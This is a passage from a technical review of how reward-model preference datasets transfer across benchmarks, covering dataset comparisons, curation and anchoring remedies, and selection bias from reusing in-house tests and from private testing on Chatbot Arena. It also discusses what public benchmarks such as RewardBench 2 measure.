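Arena 55K consists of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, while the prompts and responses in the Magpie sets were written by language models. On RewardBench, three Magpie sets rank second, third and fourth among the 39 datasets, and Arena 55K ranks 31st. On PPE Preference, Arena 55K ranks second, behind only a larger set of Arena votes, and the same Magpie sets are in the middle of the list. Magpie data leads Arena data by nearly 13 points on RewardBench but trails it by more than 5 points on PPE Preference, so a developer who used either could report a lead by choosing the benchmark.

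Part of the reversal arises because PPE Preference, like Arena 55K, takes its labels from Chatbot Arena. But Arena 55K comes second on PPE Correctness too, where the labels come from checkable answers, so a reward model trained on its votes must learn more than the tastes of the site's visitors. On RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies their style, Arena 55K is third from last.

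Each of the seven benchmarks has a different winner among the 39 datasets. The OLMo mixture has the highest mean score but comes first only on RewardBench 2. Many of the differences near the top are under a point, and Liu and colleagues report a single score for each model. A second run might therefore change some of the winners, but it would not close gaps of 10 points or more.

Transfer can be negative. The model trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data agreed with Arena voters in only 41.9% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the safer reply to a harmful request is often a refusal or a cautious answer, which most users dislike when their request is harmless.

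Wang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison before choosing the data for their large reward models. They collected 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set:

| Forum | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE objective tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
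| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 59.4 |

StackExchange was best on all five tests, while the order of Quora and Reddit varied between tests. The team also trained separate models on StackExchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2 and tested how well each predicted the preferences in the other sources. StackExchange again transferred best among the forums.

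The topic of the posts hardly mattered. Models trained only on mathematics questions or only on programming questions judged general conversation about as well as one trained on the whole site. The vote margin made little difference either. Models trained on pairs in which one answer led by one or two votes did about as well on most tests as models trained on pairs with a lead of eleven or more. Wang and colleagues conclude that users of one forum share consistent preferences whatever they discuss. Differences in moderation could produce the same pattern, since StackExchange removes poor replies more strictly than the other two. In either case, a developer who mixes topics from a single community has not tested transfer between communities.

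### More data from one source

To test whether more data from the same source improves transfer, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. They tracked the loss on 12 test sets from outside the forum and found three patterns.

On three adversarial test sets, which contain responses with planted errors or well-written answers to the wrong question, the loss fell steadily with more data for every model size. But only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six objective test sets, where answers can be checked for correctness. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding set and on instruction following, but got worse on graduate-level science questions and a harder coding set.

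On the three subjective test sets, labelled by Arena voters, expert annotators and GPT-4, more data did not help models of any size, even with style control. The loss levelled off early or rose. On safety, models trained on more data remained good at recognising harmful requests but became more likely to treat harmless ones as harmful when they looked dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game.

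The team also used the reward models to choose the best of 256 responses, which LLM judges then scored on two benchmarks. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Alpaca Eval scores peaked after about 0.6 million training pairs and Arena Hard scores after about 10 million. With more training, the reward models chose shorter responses. This suits Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concision, but not Alpaca Eval, which tends to favour long answers.

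More forum data therefore improves transfer to tests of correctness if the model is large enough, but it doesn't improve transfer to tests of which response people prefer.

### When the right answer depends on the user

All the tests so far assume that each pair has one better response. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the better response changes with the prompt. For each ordinary request, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each describing a situation that calls for one of the responses. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. With two paraphrases of each prompt, the benchmark has 13,164 prompts in 1,097 groups.

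Every prompt in a group has the same four responses, so a reward model that always favours formal, detailed answers will rank the same response first each time. That response is the intended one for only one prompt in four. The model's best-of-N accuracy, the share of prompts for which it ranks the intended response above the other three, will therefore be 25%, no better than chance.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best reached 69.97% pairwise accuracy and 49.27% best-of-N accuracy, so even the strongest models picked the wrong response for about half of the prompts. Two models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward head, reached only 31.1% and 29.9%, little better than judging by a fixed taste. One general-purpose language model that scored each response separately reached 20.0%, probably because it often gave tied scores, which the benchmark counts as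 errors.

These labels do not come from users. A language model wrote each prompt to fit one of the responses, and that response is labelled as the intended one. Other language models checked the quality, and people inspected a random 20% of the groups. Some of the reward models' errors may be reasonable disagreements about which of four competent answers suits a request. The low scores still matter for transfer, because a dataset that mostly contains one community's preferences provides little training signal for adapting to different users.

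RMGAP also provides an independent check on two reward models by Liu and colleagues. Both have 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same curated data, but one builds on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. Across the seven benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' paper, the Llama version averages 85.8 and the Qwen3 version 79.3. That lead did not carry over to RMGAP, where the Qwen3 version reaches 70.0% pairwise accuracy and the Llama version 68.0%.

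### Four remedies and their results elsewhere

**Mixing datasets.** One way to broaden a narrow dataset is to add others. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, most of the best training sets are themselves mixtures, such as those of the OLMo and Tulu projects. The combination of all the datasets averaged 68.9, half a point below the best single entry, and did not come first on any benchmark. It was still a safe choice. Arena 55K, for example, beat it on both parts of PPE but scored 6.4 points lower on average. Mixing also risks combining conflicting preferences. In early, unpublished experiments, the same team found that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to fall back on superficial cues such as text format.

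**Curation.** Liu and colleagues attribute more of their success to checking the data. Fewer than 20 annotators verified pairs with the help of search engines and language models. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-verified examples in front of them. After each round, the team looked for new pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong. Over eight rounds, the average benchmark score developed as follows:

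| Treatment of the data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels reversed instead of discarded | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs later did not improve on the starting model. Human guidance accounts for most of the difference, since automatic filtering alone added about 3 points.

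These are large gains on outside test sets, but the process may favour the kind of pair that benchmarks contain. Annotators gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues suspect that clear training preferences help because benchmark pairs also have a clear answer. Results on RMGAP support some caution. On the seven benchmarks, the curated Llama model beats a first-generation Skywork model of the same size by almost 17 points. On RMGAP, which did not exist when the team built the model, its lead over a first-generation model is only 3.3 points in pairwise accuracy and 4.6 in best-of-N accuracy.

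Filtering data with an existing reward model takes less effort. Wang and colleagues removed Quora pairs whose labels contradicted a strong reward model from their own group, and the RewardBench score of a model trained on the Quora data rose from 69.0 to 85.4. The same filter raised the score for StackExchange data by only half a point. Part of such a gain comes from copying the filter model's preferences, and that part will carry over only to tests that reward the same preferences.

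**Preference pre-training.** A third approach trains first on a large, general source and then fine-tunes on the data of interest. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three datasets of very different sizes, with and without the 15 million forum pairs beforehand. They report the gains as relative percentages, which are larger than the differences in points. For example, a rise from 60.75 to 69.30 on a coding test appears as 14.08%. In points, the average gain over their 18 reward-model tests, all with style control, comes to:

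| Fine-tuning data | Number of pairs | Gain at 7 billion parameters | Gain at 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Training on the forum pairs improves results when there is little fine-tuning data. The 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs averages 78.0 without forum training and 81.3 with it, close to the 82.0 of a model fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs without forum training. With 800,000 pairs, forum training adds almost nothing to the larger model's average, and scores fall on 7 of the 18 tests. The three fine-tuning datasets differ in quality and content as well as size, so size may not be the only reason the benefit shrinks. The gains are also concentrated in mathematics, code and factual questions. On Arena users' preferences, the 72-billion-parameter model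 gained 1.9, 1.8 and 0.8 points.

**Anchoring.** Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset damages general knowledge that the language model already had. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the reward model for moving its internal activations away from those of the copy:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_1, y_2\}} \frac{1}{d\,T_y} \sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \big\lVert h_t(x,y) - h_t^{\text{frozen}}(x,y) \big\rVert^2$$

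Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, $h_t$ is the last-layer activation vector at token $t$ of a response, $d$ is its dimension, and $T_y$ is the number of tokens in the response. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer.

For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback, and by almost 2 points on HelpSteer3 itself. Simpler forms of regularisation, such as stopping training early, helped less on both of the other datasets. Across all combinations, however, anchoring improved out-of-distribution accuracy by only about 0.9 points over simply copying the teacher's labels. The team tried three values of $\lambda$, and the smallest worked best, so an even weaker penalty might do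 better. Seven of the anchoring figures in the study's summary table differ from those in its accuracy table, by up to 0.9 points in either direction, so small differences between methods are hard to rely on.

Anchoring also helped the models choose among responses. Le and colleagues had their Llama reward models pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses. Models trained on HelpSteer3 were right 45.2% of the time without anchoring and 48.9% with it. Models trained on UltraFeedback itself were right 53.6% of the time without anchoring, so anchoring closed less than half of the gap between the two.

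One case where anchoring failed helps to explain the remaining transfer gap. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring beat its teacher by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but scored 2.61 points below the teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Other anchoring strengths and layers did not fix this. Better labels did not fix it either, as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, below the small teacher's 59.4%. A plausible explanation is that the two groups of annotators have different preferences, so learning HelpSteer3's more accurately moves a model away from Anthropic's. On a new dataset, anchored students came within 0.23 points, on average, of models trained on the original labels, but those models were 5.2 points behind models trained on the new dataset's own labels.

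## How a developer's own evaluation set can overstate a gain

Le and colleagues found that reward models trained on a dataset's own labels usually beat models trained on other data when both are tested on that dataset. In-house evaluations often give every candidate model this advantage, because the developer collects the training and test data in the same way. The advantage raises all the scores, but it inflates a reported gain only if the new model benefits from it more than the old one did.

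### Three kinds of dependence

If an in-house test set uses the same kinds of prompts and the same response-writing models as the training data, a new reward model can score higher on it by learning habits peculiar to that source, such as its typical response length. A policy can improve its score in the same way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on mixtures with different shares of conversations from Chatbot Arena and tested them on Arena Hard, whose prompts resemble those of the site's visitors. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but did little for other tasks.

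A test set can also share annotators and guidelines with the training data, even if its prompts are new. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to prefer answers that admit uncertainty. A reward model that learns this rule more thoroughly will score better in-house, whether or not users care about it. Ouyang and colleagues measured part of this effect by testing reward models on labellers whose choices they had kept out of training. The same problem arises when one language model both labels the training pairs and judges the test.

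The last kind of dependence comes from reusing the test. Each time a developer scores several versions on the same test and keeps the best, the choice depends partly on the test's random errors. This happens even if the test is otherwise independent of the training data.

A developer's evaluation set can overstate a gain because it has been used repeatedly, because of how its pairs were labelled, or because of where they came from. Each cause requires a different check. New pairs collected in the same way remove only the effect of repeated use. Having new annotators label those pairs under different guidelines shows how much of the gain depends on the original labelling. Only pairs from another source show whether the gain extends beyond the developer's own kind of data.

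### The best of k equal versions

The effect of repeated use is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer trains $k$ versions of a reward model, all of them exactly as good as the old one, with true accuracy $\mu$. The test measures version $i$ as

$$m_i = \mu + \sigma z_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the measurement error and the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The developer keeps the version with the highest $m_i$. The largest of $k$ draws lies below a value $z$ only if all $k$ of them do, which has probability $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and from that its mean:

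$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i m_i\big] - \mu = \sigma e_k, \qquad e_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

With an error of 1.5 points, roughly that of a test with 930 pairs at 70% accuracy, the winner looks better than it is by the following amounts:

| Versions tried ($k$) | $e_k$ | Average excess when $\sigma$ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
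| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

If every version has a true accuracy of 70%, the best of 20 will score 72.8% on average, and the developer will report a gain of 2.8 points although nothing has improved. Most of this false gain comes from the first few versions, and going from 20 versions to 100 adds only another point.

A fresh test set removes the excess. The winner's error on the new test is independent of the error that got it chosen, so its expected score is 70.0%. The new measurement still has an error of 1.5 points and could easily come out at 69% or 71%, but it is no longer biased upward. If the developer trains 20 more versions and uses the new set to choose among them, the excess returns.

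The calculation assumes independent errors, but versions that take the same test share some of their error. If the test happens to contain many easy pairs, every version scores too high, including the old model, and this shared error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from another. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_k$. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 versions gains 1.4 points by luck instead of 2.8.

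Versions also differ in true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of $k$ versions are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and their measurement errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The top scorer's expected lead over the average version is then $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,e_k$, where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal draws. On average, a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real. With 20 versions and $\sigma$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1.5 points, the lead is about 4.0 points and half of it is real. If $\tau$ is only 0.5 points, the lead is still about 3.0 points, but only 0.3 of them are real. Choosing the top scorer is sensible in both cases, but its score tends to overstate its true accuracy.

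### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can rarely tell how many versions of a model a developer tried. Chatbot Arena is an exception, because developers can test unreleased models there under false names, and those models appear in ordinary votes. In a sample of these votes collected between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The developers did not have to publish every result, so they could release the version with the best score.

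The team estimated the effect by simulating a family of variants with an average Arena score of 1200. In the paper's summary of findings, the lift is about 100 points for 10 variants, but in the main text it is about 50 points for 20 variants.

The team also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model, both finalists by the developer's internal metrics, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which developed these models and competes on the leaderboard.

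LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena estimates the lift at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It objects that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's error margins. It also argues that a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model, and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for.

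The selection formula explains most of the disagreement. A lift of 11 points from 50 variants implies a spread of about 5 points between their measured scores. A lift of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points, and a lift of 100 points from 10 variants implies about 65. Spreads of 27 or 65 points would mostly reflect real differences between variants, so much of the lift would be real too.

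The identical copies give a direct estimate of how much chance affects the scores. Their margins were about ±21 points, so if these are 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points. Two copies of one model would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 would be unremarkable, as LMArena argues. But the best of 27 identical copies would still gain about 22 points by chance. More votes would reduce both the error and this gain.

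LMArena's other defence is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the bias fades. If the score still includes the votes used to choose the model, the bias falls roughly in proportion to their share of all votes. After 2,000 votes in private testing and 2,000 afterwards, half the bias remains, and reducing it to a tenth takes 18,000 new votes. Counting only the votes cast after the choice would remove it at once. If the developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived. A fixed in-house set receives no new votes, so its bias doesn't fade.

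### Evidence from image classification

If selection were the main problem, gains from years of competition on one test set should disappear on a new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran old and recent models on the new sets.

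They divide the drop in accuracy from the old test set $S$ to the new one $S'$ into three parts. With $A_S$ for a model's accuracy on $S$, and $A_D$ for its accuracy on the whole population $D$ from which $S$ was drawn:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first term is the adaptivity gap, which grows when developers tune models to the old test. The second is the distribution gap, which comes from any difference between the two populations, including differences in how people chose and labelled the images. The third is the difference due to chance.

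Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test, but the order of the models hardly changed, and the gaps between them generally grew. For every point that separated two models on the old test, about 1.1 points separated them on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. PNASNet led the older ResNet-152 by 4.6 points on the original ImageNet test and by 5.2 on the new one. If the models had been heavily tuned to the old tests, the latest ones would have lost the most accuracy and the gaps would have shrunk. PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet on the old ImageNet test did disappear on the new one, where both scored 72.2%.

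Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the distribution gap, and they show that a small change in how images are selected can produce one. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The versions differed only in how many paid annotators had to recognise the object in a photograph for it to be included. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least annotator agreement and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most.

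Repeated use of a test therefore does less harm than one might expect, at least in image classification. One possible reason is that researchers tend to notice only clear improvements. A competition can enforce this with the Ladder mechanism, which reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Another possible reason is that the models were similar, so one was unlikely to score much higher than the others by luck. But the experiment can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

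The large effect of annotation rules probably carries over to preference data, where labels are even more subjective. The stable ranking of models carries over less well. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original test, with a margin of error of about half a point or less, whereas versions of a reward model may differ by a point or two on a test with a larger margin. The new image tests also imitated the original's source and annotation rules, but another developer's preference dataset may share neither. Liu and colleagues' training datasets ranked very differently from one reward-model benchmark to the next. The image results therefore support trusting a large in-house gain to hold on new data of the same kind, but they are weak evidence that a small gain will hold, or that any gain will extend to other people's preferences.

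### What in-house sets are good for

Despite these problems, a developer has good reasons to keep its own test set. Public tests may represent its users poorly, as they did for InstructGPT's customers. A developer can also replace the prompts in its own set when users' needs change or when the best models score close to 100%.

Keeping a test private matters too, because other developers can train on a published one, deliberately or by accident. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which researchers trained small language models directly on nine public tests and left out a tenth. The models often scored above 95% on the tests they had seen, but one scored 8.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when that was the test left out. Guessing among four options would have scored 25%, so part of that failure probably came from the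 format of the model's answers. The experiment shows how misleading a leaked test can be, but it doesn't measure how often developers train on one.

Keeping a test private makes it harder for outsiders to check. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, describes this tension and adopts a compromise. It withholds the live test items but plans to release a simplified version of the test software and sample items that never count towards a score. Testing a company's model still means sending the company the questions, so *M-GATE* asks for terms that forbid storing them or training on them, where the company offers such terms.

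Wang and colleagues report results on five in-house benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, open questions, creative writing and instruction following, which they say are based on Arena Hard's method. Outsiders can't inspect the prompts, test the judge for bias or count the training runs that came before the published one. Keeping the prompts private keeps them out of other developers' training data, but it doesn't stop their owner from testing against them repeatedly.

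### Development and unseen evaluations

The usual remedy is to divide the evaluations into two groups, one that the developer uses freely during development and another that the developer doesn't look at until all the decisions are final. An early open example is *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. For every skill except safety, the team matched development tests with unseen ones, and it didn't examine the unseen scores while developing the models.

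Training had three stages: imitation of example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. These are the changes in score from the end of the first stage to the final model, in points:

| Skill (development test → unseen test) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU → GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
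| Reasoning (BBH → AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH → DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval → BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval → IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the gains carried over to the unseen tests, but most of the large gain in mathematics did not. Lambert and colleagues conclude that they overfitted to MATH to some extent, mainly to its format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting notation. The trained models also used LaTeX on the unseen mathematics test, where it interfered with their reasoning and caused the scoring program to miss answers. The models may therefore have improved at mathematics by more than their unseen score reflects. The coding results also need caution, because the unseen test has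 only 148 tasks and a change of 4.1 points is about six tasks.

The team's synthetic "persona" data is a clearer case. The team generated part of it to teach models to follow precise instructions, a skill that IFEval tests with 25 kinds of checkable constraint, such as a required word count. Removing the persona data lowered the 8B model's IFEval score after the first stage from 72.8 to 53.6. On IFEval-OOD, which has 52 other constraints, the score went from 17.6 to 18.0. The 19-point gain was therefore limited to the kinds of constraint in IFEval, the test used during development.

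Lambert and colleagues also argue that models in general overfit to IFEval, because all the models they tested score far lower on IFEval-OOD. That argument is weaker, since the new constraints may just be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. A change in the models' ranking would be better evidence, and there is a small one between the final 8B Tülu model and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Tülu leads by 1.8 points on IFEval and trails by 1.8 on IFEval-OOD.

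Later projects have adopted similar divisions. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, has a suite of 43 tasks for its base models and holds out four benchmarks to prevent overfitting to the rest. Tülu 3 had used two of the four, MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Mathematics, as unseen tests and a third, BBH, as a development test. The institute's researchers may therefore already know a test well even if their current project holds it out. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) ran its held-out tests only once, after all the experiments that guided its choices.

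Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *Agaram 2.5B*, report that their Tamil language model chose the right tool on all 25 prompts of one test, but state that they had used that test to select the model. For their main comparison, they froze the final model before generating any replies to 100 sealed prompts written by people. An LLM judge preferred it to an earlier version by a net 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 14.5 to 45. The interval is wide because the test is small, but the result is not inflated by selecting the model on the same prompts.

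Some splits between development and test items rely entirely on trust. The planned *Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), for two languages spoken in Namibia, will publish all 600 of its items and ask developers not to look at 180 of them while building their systems. A stricter method is to publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) used a hash to fix a sealed test of 8,517 questions in advance. A reward-model developer could do the same with in-house preference pairs and let an auditor check the file against the hash later. This would prove that nobody had changed the test after seeing the results, but the auditor would still have to rely on the developer's records for how many versions were scored on it.

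## What public reward-model benchmarks measure and where they mislead

A real gain may not show up on a public benchmark. These benchmarks differ in what their labels represent and how often those labels are wrong, and developers have had years to tune their models to the older ones.

### Checkable labels and recorded preferences

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models, and later comparisons often add four others. One of these, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two very different parts:

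| Benchmark | Prompts | Responses | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, mostly from existing test sets | Pairs, some with a bug or false statement in the wrong response | A known defect or a rule about refusals, with checks by hand |
| RM-Bench | RewardBench's prompts | Right and subtly wrong responses, in several styles | Correctness |
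| RMB | Users' conversations from the WildChat collection | Pairs and larger sets written by language models | A language model's judgement |
| PPE Preference | Visitors' questions on Chatbot Arena | 16,038 pairs from 20 language models | The visitor's vote |
| PPE Correctness | Five public tests, including MATH and IFEval | 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts | Answer keys, unit tests and other programs |
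| JudgeBench | Difficult public tests, including MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench | Pairs with one right response | Correctness |

A label is checkable if anyone who runs the unit tests or looks up the answer will arrive at the same one. The labels in RM-Bench, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench are broadly checkable. Those in PPE Preference come from human preferences and those in RMB from a language model's judgments, so another judge could reasonably choose differently. RewardBench contains both kinds, since anyone can confirm its labels for buggy code, but its labels for refusals depend on a policy about which requests to refuse.

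Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built PPE with both kinds of label. For the part with checkable answers, they had each of four language models answer every test question 32 times, then dropped most questions that a model almost always got right or wrong. The wrong responses are therefore mistakes the models made without being told to. Frick and colleagues prefer these to planted errors, which may differ from the errors a reward model has to score during policy training. Malik and colleagues found some support for this when they built RewardBench 2. In its factuality domain, reward models had more trouble spotting natural mistakes than mistakes a language model had been instructed to make.

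Even checkable labels can favour a shortcut. Frick and colleagues included a scorer that always prefers the longer response. On PPE's coding pairs it chose the correct program only 31% of the time, so choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Only one of the 15 other entries in their comparison did better than that. Some of these responses came from Claude 3 Haiku, and the WorldPM team had found that its short programs were much more likely to be correct.

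RM-Bench directly measures how much reward models rely on style. The correct response has the more elaborate style in its easy tier, and the wrong response does in its hard tier. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores by tier. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0 on RewardBench and 92.4% on RM-Bench's easy tier, but 45.5% on the hard tier, which is worse than guessing. InternLM2-20B scores lower on RewardBench, at 90.2, but gets 62.8% on the hard tier. A developer who switched from InternLM2-20B to LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B would gain almost 5 points on RewardBench and lose 17 on the hard tier.

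### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder and less exposed to leaks. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. The team started with about 3,000 prompts, compared them with 20 common tests of language models to rule out overlap, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. Twenty language models supplied most of the responses. This variety matters because the team found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

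The table shows the six domains and the scores of the two leading models in the team's comparison. The models are Skywork's second-generation Llama model and LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter language model that acts as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Skywork V2 | LMUnit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 | 87.2 |
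| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 54.4 |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | 77.6 | 72.7 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where they should refuse, at least in part | 96.7 | 91.3 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones | 81.2 | 90.1 |
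| Average | | | 84.1 | 82.1 |

Each prompt in the first five domains has one right response and three wrong ones. Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends on whether every right answer is rated above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so one instruction-following prompt affects it about three times as much as one Focus prompt.

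Some of these labels are less certain than others. Programs check the constraints, and people checked every mathematics item. For factuality, the team relied on two language models and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. Discarding these items removes doubtful labels but also close cases, and it leaves any errors the two models share.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Part of that drop comes from the new format, which requires a model to rank the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. If a reward model ranks each pair correctly with probability 0.93 and its errors are independent, it ranks the correct response above all three wrong ones with probability 0.93³, or about 0.80. Its score would fall 13 points even if the individual comparisons were no harder. In practice, errors on the same prompt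 are correlated, so the loss from the format is probably smaller.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported a slightly higher average of 85.0 for its own system, in which the language model Qwen3.5-27B judges responses using a library of rubrics and checking tools. The same language model scored 81.1 without the library. An average near 84 has a standard error of about one point, so the lead over Skywork's 84.1 could be chance. The comparison also omits a Skywork version trained on more data. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) reports that this version beat every other model on all the benchmarks in Skywork's paper.

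Models with similar average scores can have very different strengths. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge that scores 81.9 on precise instruction following, compared with 64.1 for a Skywork model. On safety, the judge scores 72.4 and the Skywork model scores 96.7.

Published scores also come from different versions of the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes Ties and reserves 500 prompts for developing its method, which leaves 1,263 for testing. Excluding Ties alone can change a ranking. LMUnit's Llama version leads Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 80.5 to 78.4 with Ties, but trails it by 78.5 to 79.5 without them. The wording of the prompt also affects scores when language models are used as judges. In Frick and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 averaged 68% on PPE Correctness in its Arena Hard set-up and 59% in its Alpaca set-up.

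### Signs of tuning to the first version

Malik and colleagues tested their own reward models and outside ones on both versions of RewardBench. The two scores agreed less closely for the outside models. The team sees this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first version, raising their scores there without a matching improvement on the second. The team had trained its own models for other purposes, such as improving the final policy.

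A difference in spread could produce the same pattern, because correlations tend to be higher when models differ widely in quality. For 17 of the team's own models, the correlation between the two versions is 0.97, but their scores on the first version run from 21.9 to 89.3 because the team had trained some of them on reversed labels as a control. Without the three weakest models, the correlation is about 0.90. The eight older outside reward models in Liu and colleagues' main comparison all score between 89.0 and 95.1 on the first version. Within such a narrow range, small peculiarities of a model can change its rank even if nobody has tuned it.

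The correlation between other pairs of benchmarks also depends partly on which models are compared. RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference have a correlation of 0.89 among the 17 models from Malik and colleagues. Zhilin Wang points out that the correlation is 0.03 in Liu and colleagues' comparison of leading open models.

Training data offers another explanation. Two of Malik and colleagues' models had the same starting model and training settings. One learned only from Skywork's preference data, and the other also learned from the Tülu project's data:

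| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
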